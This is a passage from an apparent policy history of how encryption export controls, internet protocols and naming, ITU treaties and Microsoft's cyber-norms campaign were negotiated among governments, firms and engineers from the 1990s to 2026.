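1. explain American policy to "key countries" and ask for their views;
2. seek agreement that encryption must work across borders, and that public safety and national security require "timely lawful access" to encrypted material;
3. win support for the OECD guidelines and urge governments to finish them in February 1997;
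4. help along the bilateral talks in which agencies were discussing how to share keys or decrypted text for police work;
5. start working out with other governments a worldwide system for managing keys, with key recovery built in.

His instructions were to say that the United States had no "preconceived solution" for the worldwide system, but also to seek general agreement that key sharing would use key escrow or trusted third parties. They also mentioned the national interest in keeping American firms strong in foreign encryption markets.

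The two routes were meant to support each other. Governments that accepted lawful access in private would have found it harder to oppose at the OECD, and a strong OECD text would have made key-sharing agreements easier to defend at home. But the OECD's expert group finished its draft in December 1996, within weeks of Aaron's appointment, so his visits could affect only the final stage.

American embassies were involved before Aaron's appointment as envoy. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, obtained more than 500 pages of his travel records after a year-long legal battle. They include messages about encryption policy sent before his appointment to nine American embassies, including those in Tel Aviv and Moscow. As envoy, Aaron visited Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, and the European Union's institutions in Brussels. The records indicate that he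 also went to South Africa and met Russian finance officials and a Latvian diplomat. Japan asked him to keep the meetings secret from the press.

The talks went best in London. Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK), a British campaign group, published American records of a meeting there on 20 December 1996, the second in a series. The records describe the two countries' approaches as "actively compatible". The American side promised to send its draft legislation, invited comments on its export regulations and proposed joint pilot projects. In March 1997 the British government opened a consultation on licensing companies to hold keys. The campaigners concluded that Washington had privately influenced British policy. The timing is consistent with that, but the released pages do not show which side had the ideas first.

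### What Aaron claimed and what governments thought

By 28 January 1997 Aaron had held high-level talks with France, Britain, Germany, Belgium, Canada and the European Commission. That day he told a conference of encryption companies in San Francisco that all the governments he had consulted supported lawful access in principle and accepted trusted third parties or key escrow as a possible mechanism. He advised the companies to plan for key recovery as "a growing international requirement".

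Two months later the governments looked much less united. *U.S. Rebuffed in Global Proposal For Eavesdropping on the Internet*, a *New York Times* report (Markoff, 1997), described the leading industrial countries as deeply divided. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a later history of the policy by Jarvis and Martin, counts four governments as opponents.

| Government | Position on key recovery in 1997 |
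|---|---|
| France | In favour; it had already passed a law requiring users to take part in such a system |
| Britain | In favour until the change of government in May, doubtful afterwards |
| Japan | Resisted at first, but was reportedly moving closer to the American position |
| Germany | Divided: the Interior Ministry wanted some restrictions, the Justice and Economics ministries opposed them |
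| Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland | Opposed on civil liberties grounds, according to Jarvis and Martin |

The four opponents may have been less firm than this suggests. At the time, Markoff wrote only that they had policies protecting privacy. In Denmark, a government committee concluded in April 1997 that it could neither ban encryption nor regulate its sale for the moment. *EU*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, notes that the committee planned to consider a voluntary scheme for depositing keys.

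Aaron's claim had some basis. When officials asked the OECD delegates whether their governments wished to give up the right to lawful access, none said yes. But his summary blurred the difference between wanting the power to read criminals' messages and wanting an international system designed in Washington. His own speech also reported that virtually every government disliked the American decision, announced in October, to let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery for a time, and that many suspected the United States of seeking a commercial advantage. The complaint makes sense if these governments had been relying on American export controls to keep strong encryption out of their own countries.

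British and French support did not start a persuasion cascade. Both governments had wanted controls for their own reasons, so their agreement gave doubtful governments little new information. Froomkin suspected that Washington might be orchestrating foreign demand for key escrow so that it could sell the policy at home, but he offered this only as a possibility.

### What the OECD guidelines left out

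The OECD's 29 members adopted its guidelines on 27 March 1997 without recommending key recovery or proposing an international system for it. Under Principle 6, national policies "may allow lawful access" to encrypted data or keys (OECD 1997), but the principle should not be read as implying that governments should, or should not, pass laws to allow it. Other principles favour market-led development and a right for users to choose their encryption, subject to the law. The Americans did get a sentence suggesting that key management systems could be the basis of a possible solution, and another saying that governments might arrange cross-border access through bilateral or multilateral agreements. Baker told Markoff that the United States had probably been more successful in raising awareness than in getting the guidelines to endorse key recovery.

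The OECD worked fairly quickly, taking about fifteen months to go from the first expert meeting to a text that 29 governments accepted. Its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997) records reviews in 2002, 2007, 2012 and 2017, all of which found no need for revision. However, the text is easy to comply with, since a government could claim to follow it whether it required key escrow or forbade it.

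The United States had started the OECD process to build support for key escrow, but campaigners against key escrow were soon citing the resulting guidelines in support of their own case. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by GILC, a coalition of internet freedom groups, found that a growing number of countries had adopted encryption policies "driven by the OECD guidelines", and that the trend was towards looser controls. GILC wanted that outcome, so it may have exaggerated the OECD's influence.

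In October 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow. It argued that criminals could download encryption software from the internet or hide encrypted messages inside other data, so restrictions would mainly leave law-abiding people unprotected. It added that users who feared monitoring "may prefer remaining in the anonymous off-line world".

### The companies lobbied one capital

American firms and the American government both saw it as a problem that foreign competitors faced looser rules. Aaron wanted to tighten rules abroad, while the companies wanted Washington to loosen its own. Pressman (1998) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. claims victory on global encryption exports*, that the companies had not asked for tighter controls in other countries. They therefore had little reason to travel to foreign capitals to promote key recovery.

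In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. Licences would last six months at a time, so a firm that made no progress could lose its licence. After two years, exports with keys longer than 40 bits would need key recovery. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and the encryption firm RSA, formed a "key recovery alliance" that month, and it grew to more than fifty.

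This apparent rapid adoption was a weak sign of agreement, because the companies received something of immediate commercial value in return for a promise about future products. In September 1997, while RSA was a member of the alliance, its chief executive, Jim Bidzos, compared key recovery to giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later recalled that some members wanted to help and others simply did not want to refuse a government proposal.

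Much of the lobbying against the controls came from Microsoft, often through trade associations. Bidzos and Bill Gates once spent a day planning how to bring them down. Industry groups published the counts of foreign products and funded work by privacy campaigners. They also cited a survey, from an interested side, which forecast that the controls would probably lead to $60 billion in lost revenue and 200,000 lost jobs by 2002. According to an Intel executive's testimony to Congress, the maker of the email program Lotus Notes lost a large sale to the Swedish government after the press there reported how the export version handled its keys. That version used 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 of the bits so that the US government could read them and had to search only the other 40.

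### Explaining the failure

Jarvis and Martin asked why the policy failed. They requested 55 interviews and obtained eleven, which they held by video between January and March 2021. The interviewees included former officials from the NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House, as well as industry representatives, academics and privacy campaigners. All were asked the same questions, which covered four possible causes:

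- **Cryptographers.** Philip Zimmermann's free program PGP had put strong encryption on the internet, but interviewees remembered it as too hard for ordinary people to use. Critics also challenged key escrow on technical grounds. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1998), an update of a 1997 report by cryptographers, warned of substantial costs and risks at the scale the police wanted. Jim Dempsey, a privacy advocate, thought the report had stopped officials from saying "Trust us".
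- **Courts.** In 1996 a judge in California ruled that the source code of an encryption program is speech that the constitution protects. Another, in Washington, dismissed a similar challenge to the export rules. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, called the rulings the "main driver" of the policy's end. McConnell recalled that briefing papers for the president never treated them as material.
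- **Congress.** Members introduced bills both for and against controls, and none passed. No interviewee thought this decisive.
- **Industry.** Most interviewees gave this as the main cause. The companies argued that foreign customers would not buy products with built-in access for the American government.

Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry's objections were most likely decisive. Their best evidence comes from interviewees on the government's side, including McConnell and Dorothy Denning, an academic who had publicly backed the Clipper chip. These interviewees had less reason than a lobbyist to exaggerate the companies' influence. But the study drew on only eleven people's accounts of events more than twenty years earlier. All eleven had worked on the American side of the debate, so it has no first-hand account of why Germany, Japan or Denmark resisted.

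Foreign resistance may have mattered more than the four headings suggest. The companies' case rested on a prediction that customers and governments abroad would reject key recovery, and the OECD and the European Commission made that prediction credible. Dempsey and Marc Rotenberg, the head of EPIC, both thought the OECD text had been particularly influential in Washington. A 2003 study suggested that wide support abroad might have allowed the administration to win over Congress. Baker, by contrast, thought nobody had examined the companies' claim closely. He said a product sold in Turkey could have had its keys held there, under Turkish court orders.

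The policy's end date is also uncertain. Jarvis and Martin put it around late 1997, but supporters of key recovery were still pressing for it abroad a year later.

### Wassenaar: a limit with an expiry date

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate export controls on weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War body through which the United States and its allies had kept technology from the Soviet bloc. Any COCOM member could veto another's exports, but Wassenaar's 33 founding members did not keep this veto when they adopted the arrangement in July 1996. Members agree on a common control list by consensus, but the list is not legally binding, and each government decides how to apply it and which exports to license.

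At first the list exempted encryption software that anyone could buy in a shop. American officials considered this a loophole, since their own law controlled such software. In Vienna on 2 and 3 December 1998 the members agreed to:

- free all encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits, along with some consumer goods such as DVD systems and cordless phones;
- control mass-market software for the first time, but only above 64 bits;
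- let the 64-bit limit lapse after two years unless every member agreed to renew it.

The two main accounts of the meeting, from the US and German governments, differ sharply, with each government stressing the clauses that suited it. *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), a US government release in the USIS Washington File, credited a two-year American effort with closing "a significant loophole". The German Economics Ministry announced that members had loosened controls and kept out key recovery. Its statement, translated in Möller's *German government press release on Wassenaar* (1998), adds that certain states had asked for special treatment for key recovery products and failed to get it. The Government of Canada's *Notice to Exporters* listed both new controls and liberalisations.

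In two days the meeting produced a common limit accepted by 33 governments, which bilateral visits had not done. Members applied it unevenly, and some did not control software that people downloaded from the internet. In May 1999 the US attorney general, Janet Reno, wrote to the German justice minister that this gap would make the controls "immaterial". An adviser at the German Economics Ministry replied that German policy rested on the free availability of encryption, and her attempt to repair a multilateral rule by bilateral persuasion failed. The United States kept controlling mass-market products above 56 bits, so American firms still faced stricter rules than the agreement required. Internet engineers, who were then building encryption into the network's protocols, also objected, and the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) said that two of their leading bodies "deplore" the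 changes.

The campaign then lost its main allies. In January 1999 France abandoned mandatory key deposit and raised the limit on encryption for domestic use from 40 to 128 bits, partly to avoid isolation from its trading partners. In Britain, the change of party in 1997 had brought doubts about mandatory key escrow, but the Labour government dropped it from its plans for electronic commerce only in May 1999, for commercial reasons. An official review had found that it would hurt the country's chances of becoming a leading place to trade online.

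Washington retreated in stages. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), a December 1998 rule allowed exports of 56-bit encryption worldwide and of stronger products to banks, health bodies and online merchants in listed countries. In September 1999 the administration proposed much wider liberalisation and funding for an FBI centre to help police deal with encryption. In January 2000 it let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a technical review, without requiring key recovery. The European Union relaxed its own rules later that year, and the United States then eased exports to EU countries and several other close partners.

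Wassenaar's members removed the 64-bit limit in December 2000, two years after adopting it, and BIS, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, later changed American rules to match. Removing an item from the control list normally requires consensus, but this limit would expire unless members agreed to renew it. Any one member could therefore end it by refusing, and Germany had already made its reluctance clear.

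### Intrusion software: a rule that was hard to correct

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members used the same list to control surveillance tools. Journalists and researchers had reported that European firms were selling these tools to repressive governments, and Britain and France proposed controls. One of the new entries concerned "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a device's defences to extract data or take control of it. The entry covered systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

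That wording caused trouble for people who defend computers. A researcher who finds a flaw in foreign software often has to send its maker the technical details, sometimes with a working demonstration of an attack. Many feared this would now need an export licence, which would obstruct the norm of responsible disclosure. The European Union began to apply the new entries at the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015 and received many objections from security researchers and companies such as Google. The department shelved the draft, and in 2016 the American government asked the other members to rewrite the entry.

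The companies again directed much of their effort at Washington, and this time they won there within months. But Washington could not change the common list alone, and in December 2016 the other members refused most of its request. A year later they agreed to exempt the disclosure of software flaws and the exchange of information in response to cyber incidents. The United States put the controls into force in March 2022, more than eight years after it had accepted them in Vienna.

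The 2013 entry on intrusion software outlasted the 64-bit encryption limit largely because its critics, rather than its supporters, had to get agreement. The entry had no expiry date, so critics had to persuade about forty governments to amend it. Opponents of the encryption limit only had to wait for it to expire.

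## Internet names and protocols: rules set by engineers, firms and governments

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that carry email and web pages. Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members are governments, it has no formal members. Anyone can join its mailing lists for free, and a civil servant who joins has the same standing as a student. In 2013, when newspapers revealed how much internet traffic the NSA was collecting, an NSA employee was co-chairing a research group that advises the IETF on cryptography. Other participants asked for his removal, but he kept the post.

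Most regular participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) work for technology companies. Under IETF rules they speak as individuals, so a firm gains influence mainly by sending many good engineers.

### From draft to protocol

A protocol usually goes through five steps:

1. Someone posts an Internet-Draft, a proposal that expires after six months unless its author updates it.
2. If enough people want to work on the problem, a working group adopts the draft and argues over it, mostly by email.
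3. The group's chair judges whether it has reached "rough consensus".
4. The whole IETF can comment, usually for two weeks, and a steering group of senior participants then reviews the text.
5. An editor publishes it as an RFC, short for "Request for Comments", which anyone may read and use without charge.

IETF working groups decide by rough consensus rather than by voting. At meetings a chair may ask people to hum for or against an idea, which shows how the room leans without a count. IETF guidelines put 51 per cent support below rough consensus and 99 per cent above it, and leave the chair to judge cases in between. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, argues that chairs should weigh objections rather than count supporters. Suppose 100 engineers support a design and five point out that it fails on slow networks. If nobody can answer the five, the group has no rough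 consensus. If the group has considered the problem and has a good answer, the chair may go ahead even if the five still object.

By the same reasoning, a small group can prevail over a larger one. A company could tell a hundred employees to join the list and repeat an objection that the group has already answered, and the chair could still declare consensus against them. At ISO, by contrast, a large enough minority can block a draft. Resnick wrote partly because he thought the practice was getting worse. He complained that inexperienced chairs were treating hums as votes, and that people were leaving groups convinced that consensus meant "horrible compromises".

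Engineers also test drafts in real software. The IETF went through 28 drafts of TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, between 2014 and 2018. When browser makers tried early versions with real users, some companies' network equipment dropped the connections because it did not recognise the new format. The IETF then made the opening messages look like those of the older version. A protocol can become a "proposed standard" without working software, but it reaches the highest level only after at least two independent implementations work together and are in wide use.

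A protocol takes effect when software makers and network operators install it, without any government ratifying it, so how fast it spreads depends on who has to act and what they gain. IPv6, which provides far more internet addresses than the older IPv4, has spread slowly. The IETF published its main specification in 1998, but fewer than 1 per cent of Google's users connected through IPv6 in mid-2012, and only about 45 per cent in 2025. A network that installs IPv6 gains little until others do, and must keep running IPv4 in the meantime. Encrypting a web page is easier because only the browser and the website need to support it.

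### Treating surveillance as an attack

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA. IETF participants debated them at a meeting in Vancouver that November, and six months later the IETF published its response, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014). It recorded a consensus that large-scale, indiscriminate surveillance is an attack on privacy and that protocol designers should make it harder where they can. Farrell worked at Trinity College Dublin and Tschofenig at ARM, a British chip designer.

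They used "attack" in a technical sense, for behaviour that defeats, without their agreement, the intentions of the people communicating, whatever the attacker's motive. A protocol cannot distinguish a police service from a criminal gang if both tap the same cable in the same way, so it cannot block only the gang. Cryptographers had made a similar argument against key escrow.

Designers need not add a section on surveillance to every document, but if someone asks whether they have considered it, they need "a good answer". Farrell and Tschofenig also accepted that operators must monitor traffic to run networks and filter spam, and that networks too opaque to manage would benefit nobody.

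The IETF's leading bodies had already published similar statements on cryptography in August 1996, while Washington was promoting key recovery, and on wiretapping in May 2000. RFC 7258, however, was published as the consensus of the whole community, after the debate in Vancouver and long exchanges by email. Bortzmeyer (2014), in *RFC 7258 : Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, called it entirely political, and meant this as praise. Farrell and Tschofenig put the legal and political side of surveillance outside the IETF's scope, but Bortzmeyer has a point, since a rule that makes mass interception more expensive changes what governments can do.

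The rule influenced later designs but did not settle every dispute. TLS 1.3 removed a method that let anyone holding a website's long-term key decrypt traffic recorded earlier. In 2016 representatives of American banks asked the working group to keep the method, which they used to inspect traffic inside their own networks. The group refused, and in 2018 ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant that allowed such inspection. Another group could not agree to make encryption compulsory in HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol, and left it optional in 2015. Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, then made it compulsory in practice by supporting HTTP/2 only on encrypted connections.

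### How most of the web came to use encryption

HTTPS encrypts web traffic. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a signed confirmation that a particular key belongs to that site. Browsers accept certificates only from organisations they trust, called certificate authorities, most of which used to charge for them. Mozilla has measured the share of pages that Firefox loads over HTTPS.

| Date | Pages loaded over HTTPS in Firefox | Events around that time |
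|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | Under a third | The IETF publishes RFC 7258 in May |
| December 2015 | About 39 per cent | Let's Encrypt begins offering free certificates to everyone |
| Start of 2017 | About 46 per cent | Chrome and Firefox begin warning about unencrypted pages that ask for passwords |
| End of 2017 | 67 per cent | |
| End of 2018 | 77 per cent | Chrome has labelled all unencrypted pages "not secure" since July |
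| February 2020 | 81 per cent | Let's Encrypt issues its billionth certificate |

Google's figures for Chrome are higher, at 95 to 99 per cent of pages from about 2020.

RFC 7258 probably explains little of this rise directly. It was addressed to protocol designers and set no requirements for websites. Large services such as Gmail (2010) and Facebook (2013) had already made HTTPS the default. The Snowden documents also gave companies their own reasons to encrypt, which makes the RFC's effect even harder to isolate.

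Free certificates made a bigger difference, mostly for small sites. Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and researchers at the University of Michigan helped to set up Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority whose software obtains and renews certificates automatically. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for 223 million domain names and had more valid certificates than all other authorities combined. But people spend much of their time on a few large sites, whose owners could always afford a certificate.

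For those sites, pressure from browser makers is the better explanation. Google counted 37 of the 100 most popular sites using HTTPS by default in late 2016, 71 a year later and 83 by July 2018. The price of a certificate cannot have held these sites back. During that period, browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted pages. In 2014, Google had also started to rank encrypted pages slightly higher in its search results.

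This division of credit is rough, because the causes overlapped and nobody ran a controlled comparison. For example, free certificates made the warnings defensible, since Google could hardly have labelled millions of hobby sites insecure if their owners had needed to pay to remove the label. The IETF standardised the Let's Encrypt method for issuing certificates only in 2019, more than three years after the service opened.

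Firms led at every step after 2014 and did not need to persuade any government. They have also enforced the norm against a government. In July 2019 internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government certificate that would have let the state read their encrypted traffic. The next month Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject it. A government with more control over its network can still block traffic it cannot read. Since 2020 China has cut off connections that use an experimental method to hide which site a user is visiting.

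### One list of names

Several protocols can coexist on the internet, but names need a single authority. If two organisations could assign the same name to different websites, users would not know which site they would reach. The root is the top of the domain name system, a short master list of endings such as .com and .de. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, managed it for years under American research contracts.

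In June 1998 the US Commerce Department proposed handing the job to a private non-profit body. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was founded in California that September, and in November it signed a memorandum of understanding with the department. A contract in 2000 gave it the technical work of managing the root and the central pool of addresses, but the department still had to approve any change to the root before it took effect. The US government led the creation of a body that businesses and engineers largely run.

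Governments advise ICANN through a committee but have no votes on its board. In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied for the domain ending .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected because the Amazon region lies partly in their territory, and they persuaded the whole committee to advise against the application. ICANN rejected it in 2014, but Amazon won an independent review in 2017, and the name went live in 2020.

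### Objections at the World Summit on the Information Society

Many governments objected to American power over the root at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. China, Brazil and Iran were among those that wanted governments to share control. The Commerce Department announced in mid-2005 that it would keep its role. That September the European Union, which had until then been closer to the American view, proposed a new international arrangement.

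The United States responded with a bilateral appeal while the multilateral talks were under way. On 7 November Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to British foreign secretary Jack Straw, whose country held the EU presidency, and urged the Europeans to reconsider. The EU did not press its proposal in Tunis. The timing suggests the letter helped, though the talks were already near a deadline and the Europeans had not agreed on a design for a replacement.

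The summit left ICANN and its contract with the American government in place. It created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to governments, companies and campaigners, which discusses policy but cannot make decisions. Governments also agreed not to interfere with one another's national internet address endings, such as .br.

### The end of the American role in 2016

Snowden's documents weakened the American claim to be a neutral guardian. In October 2013 the heads of ICANN, the IETF and other technical bodies met in Montevideo and called for faster internationalisation of ICANN. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role if internet users, companies and engineers could agree on a plan. It ruled out any plan that gave the role to governments or an intergovernmental body.

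Writing the plan and getting the department's approval took two and a half years. Four American states sued to stop the handover, a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. Since then no government has had to approve changes to the root. Representatives of ICANN's various groups gained the power to remove its directors and reject its budget. The board now needs a 60 per cent majority to reject advice that the governments' committee has given unanimously. ICANN remains a Californian corporation under American law.

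An early test of ICANN's independence came in 2022, when Ukraine asked it to revoke the Russian domain endings, including .ru, days after Russia's full-scale invasion. ICANN refused within days, saying its job is to keep the system working, not to punish anyone.

### Dubai, 2012: the intergovernmental route

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, offered governments another way to set rules. Only its member states vote on treaties. In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise its International Telecommunication Regulations, which dated from 1988, when state telephone companies still dominated.

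Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and several other states circulated a proposal to give governments equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, but withdrew it after it leaked. The much milder final text asked states to work for secure networks and act against bulk unsolicited messages. A non-binding resolution encouraged the ITU to take part in internet discussions. Critics feared that the clause on messages could justify filtering what people write.

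The ITU's secretary-general had promised to work by consensus, but near the end Iran demanded a vote on a sentence about states' right of access to telecommunication services. The sentence passed 77 to 33, with eight abstentions. The United States then announced that it would not sign.

| Signed the 2012 text (89 states) | Refused or did not sign in Dubai (55 delegations) |
|---|---|
| Russia, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Korea, Mexico, Turkey, South Africa and Nigeria, among others | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, India, Kenya and all EU members, among others |

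Governments led both the support for the treaty and the opposition to it. Google campaigned publicly against it, and American companies sent people with the US delegation, but governments were the ones that refused it.

The split produced two sets of regulations. The 2012 version binds only the states that accepted it, and the 1988 version still applies to the rest. If only the 89 signatories are bound, the newer text governs 3,916 of the 18,721 possible pairs of today's 194 members, or about a fifth.

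The practical effect was small because internet companies mostly exchange traffic under private contracts, which neither text governs. Three expert groups have reviewed the regulations since 2016 without agreeing on their future, and ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that members disagreed on basic facts. One group of governments surveyed operators in its region and found none that used the regulations, while another, from the former Soviet states, found operators that referred to them in their contracts. Both findings may be right, since old state telephone companies are more likely to have kept the old rules. Some members thought having two versions was harmless because the law of treaties determines which one applies, but others thought it damaged the ITU's standing.

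### Reviews and new protocols since Dubai

In September 2019 Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment, presented "New IP" at the ITU together with two Chinese telephone companies and China's industry ministry. They argued that the internet's basic protocol was too old for uses such as remote surgery. Critics said the design could give operators new ways to cut off particular users. In March 2020 the IETF said that it saw no need for a replacement and that such work belonged with the bodies that maintain the existing protocol. ITU members did not adopt New IP, though related ideas later appeared under other names.

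Taking the idea to the ITU made sense for its sponsors. A company engineer can stop a poor design at the IETF by showing that it does not work, but at the ITU governments make the final decision, and some countries rely on ITU standards when buying equipment. The DNS Research Federation, which favours the present order, considered several proposals at the ITU's 2024 standards assembly objectionable. It and its allies held them off after hard negotiation.

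The UN General Assembly adopted the outcome of its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. The text made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. It also asked the secretary-general to propose stable funding for the forum, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. The forum still cannot make binding decisions.

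As with the 1998 encryption limits, agreement on the wording did not settle what the rule was, and each side read the text as supporting its own position. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, welcomed it in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) as a reaffirmation of the "multistakeholder model", in which companies, engineers and campaigners share decisions with governments. RCC, the communications body of former Soviet states, described the same text as a step towards consolidating a multilateral approach.

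The dispute then moved to the ITU's main conference, which met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The EU had settled its position in June, and the Council of the EU restated its support for the multistakeholder model. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported an African proposal to change how the ITU reviews the 1988 and 2012 regulations. Other members wanted to end the review or reopen treaty talks. Of the ITU's 194 members, 179 attended and 158 signed the conference's final acts. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* noted that the ITU had not announced by 28 November how the dispute over the regulations ended.

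### Dependence on a shared network or American power

Supporters of the present order often say it lasts because a country that left the shared root or the common protocols would cut its businesses off from everyone else's. The argument resembles Blum's example of radio frequencies. The record since 2012 is consistent with it. States that signed in Dubai kept using the same names and protocols as states that refused. When Washington gave up its power over the root, no large country set up a rival that others joined. Even China, which has the strictest controls on content, still runs its networks on IETF protocols.

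Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, calls the arrangement "U.S.-brokered" and thinks Beijing had to accept its norms in the 1990s because it lacked the power to change them. American leverage explains some outcomes better than dependence does. The Commerce Department could refuse to share control in 2005 because it held the contract, and it could exclude an intergovernmental successor in 2014 because nobody else could end the contract. American organisations also make Chrome, Safari and Firefox, which is why their decisions in California could defeat Kazakhstan's certificate.

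Dependence explains why states stayed on one network, but it would have protected an ITU-run system just as well once everyone relied on it. The fact that engineers and companies came to run the network instead of the ITU is better explained by American power. RFC 7258 is hard to explain by American power alone, because the NSA provoked it and American firms did much of the work of putting it into effect. Those firms had commercial reasons to do so, as customers abroad had begun to doubt them.

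Durable protocols have not kept the internet open. Basu notes that India and Indonesia, both democracies, now use tactics such as blocking and shutdowns that once seemed limited to authoritarian states. A government can do this while following every IETF standard, because the protocols determine how data travels but don't require governments to let it through.

It may become easier to judge how much American power matters as Washington withdraws from bodies that promote online freedom. It has not left the ITU, whose American-sponsored secretary-general won 164 of 173 votes in November 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. China has sold network equipment across Africa, Asia and Latin America. Protocols spread when they are installed, so a supplier with enough equipment in place could introduce its own without winning a vote at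 the ITU, much as Google and Mozilla spread encryption. So far, according to Basu, developing countries have bought Chinese technology without endorsing China's wider vision of how states should govern it.

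## Rules for state conduct in cyberspace and Microsoft's diplomacy

Google and Mozilla could push websites to encrypt their traffic without asking any government. Microsoft needed governments to agree, because it wanted them to promise to stop attacking companies and their customers. Its campaign, now more than a decade old, is the clearest older case of a firm asking governments to accept a norm. Governments also worked on rules for state conduct in cyberspace themselves, at the United Nations and in direct talks between the United States and China.

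### From norms papers to a "Digital Geneva Convention"

Microsoft was attending diplomatic conferences on cybersecurity by December 2011. In October 2013 it published five principles for governments and industry, including transparency and proportionality, as Hurel and Lobato record in *Unpacking Cyber Norms*. The principles were too general to restrain anyone. In 2015 Microsoft published a paper proposing specific limits on what states may do. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Private Companies Take the Lead on Cyber Security* (War on the Rocks, 2018) that some officials asked why Microsoft had written rules for governments and none for industry. Microsoft added norms for industry in a second paper in 2016, and critics then asked, he writes, why only one company was making the case.

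In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", named after the treaties that protect people in war. Governments would promise to:

1. leave technology companies, the private sector and critical infrastructure alone;
2. help companies to detect attacks and recover from them;
3. report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them;
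4. show restraint in developing cyberweapons;
5. prevent such weapons from spreading;
6. limit offensive operations so as to avoid mass damage.

Two months later Smith published three supporting documents. According to Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*, they contained clauses for the treaty, principles for technology firms and a plan for an independent body to identify attackers. In May the WannaCry malware spread around the world through a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret until someone stole its attack tool. Smith then renewed his call, and WannaCry was a good example of why his third demand mattered.

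No government put the convention forward for negotiation. Hurel and Lobato found that officials pointed to the many existing frameworks and struggled to see what a new treaty would add. Other sceptics replied that some of the danger came from insecure software, which is the industry's responsibility. By November 2018 Smith was calling the convention a "long-term aspiration".

### Working through foreign ministries

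In Microsoft's *Cyberspace and the future of global diplomacy*, two of its "digital diplomats", Nemanja Malisevic and Kaja Ciglic, describe how the company tries to influence treaties. Malisevic says that only states can propose a treaty or ask for changes to a text in formal talks. His team therefore meets foreign ministries, one at a time or in groups, and tries to convince them that Microsoft's positions serve a common interest, so that they will argue for those positions in the talks. Smith describes the aim as giving companies and campaigners "a voice, not a vote".

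Microsoft hired people who understood diplomatic negotiations, including former diplomats from the UN and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It could also offer governments things that a campaign group could not. Since 2003 it has run a programme that gives governments controlled access to the source code of some products, and it later opened centres for this in the United States, Belgium, Singapore, Brazil and China. This resembles the testing that makes a government's approval more informative to others, but only if officials inspect the code. One interviewee told Hurel and Lobato that a particular country's government had never requested it.

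Ciglic adds that many countries mainly want practical help with urgent problems and may agree to anything that seems to offer it, even a text that could later harm free speech. She was explaining why Russia and other authoritarian states have succeeded, but a company offering training and technical support benefits from the same weakness. Poulsen found this weakness among the officials who signed investment treaties.

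DGA Group's *Developing and securing multilateral agreement on global cyber norms* also describes how the consultancy helped build such a campaign for an unnamed "global technology company", almost certainly Microsoft, since the work led to the two initiatives described below. The consultants met leading experts, then approached governments, companies and organisations to "identify and rally a core coalition". They drafted non-binding norms, which they hoped would eventually become binding, and planned how to win more supporters. The account is advertising and may overstate the firm's part, but it shows that the promoters chose their first allies before they asked the wider world to sign, much as Sebenius recommends.

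### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord

In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies announced the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. It answered both earlier complaints, since it set rules for industry and had many sponsors. Members promise to:

- protect all their customers, whatever the motive for an attack;
- refuse to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises";
- help users and developers to improve their own security;
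- cooperate with one another on threats and software flaws.

The accord is self-regulation and needed no government's consent. It had 110 members by July 2019 and now has more than 160. Gorwa and Peez analysed the first 110 in a chapter of Broeders and van den Berg's *Governing Cyberspace* (2020). Of these, 63 were American and 39 European, and none came from China, Russia or Israel. Facebook had joined, but Google had not. Apple and Amazon were also missing in the accord's first months.

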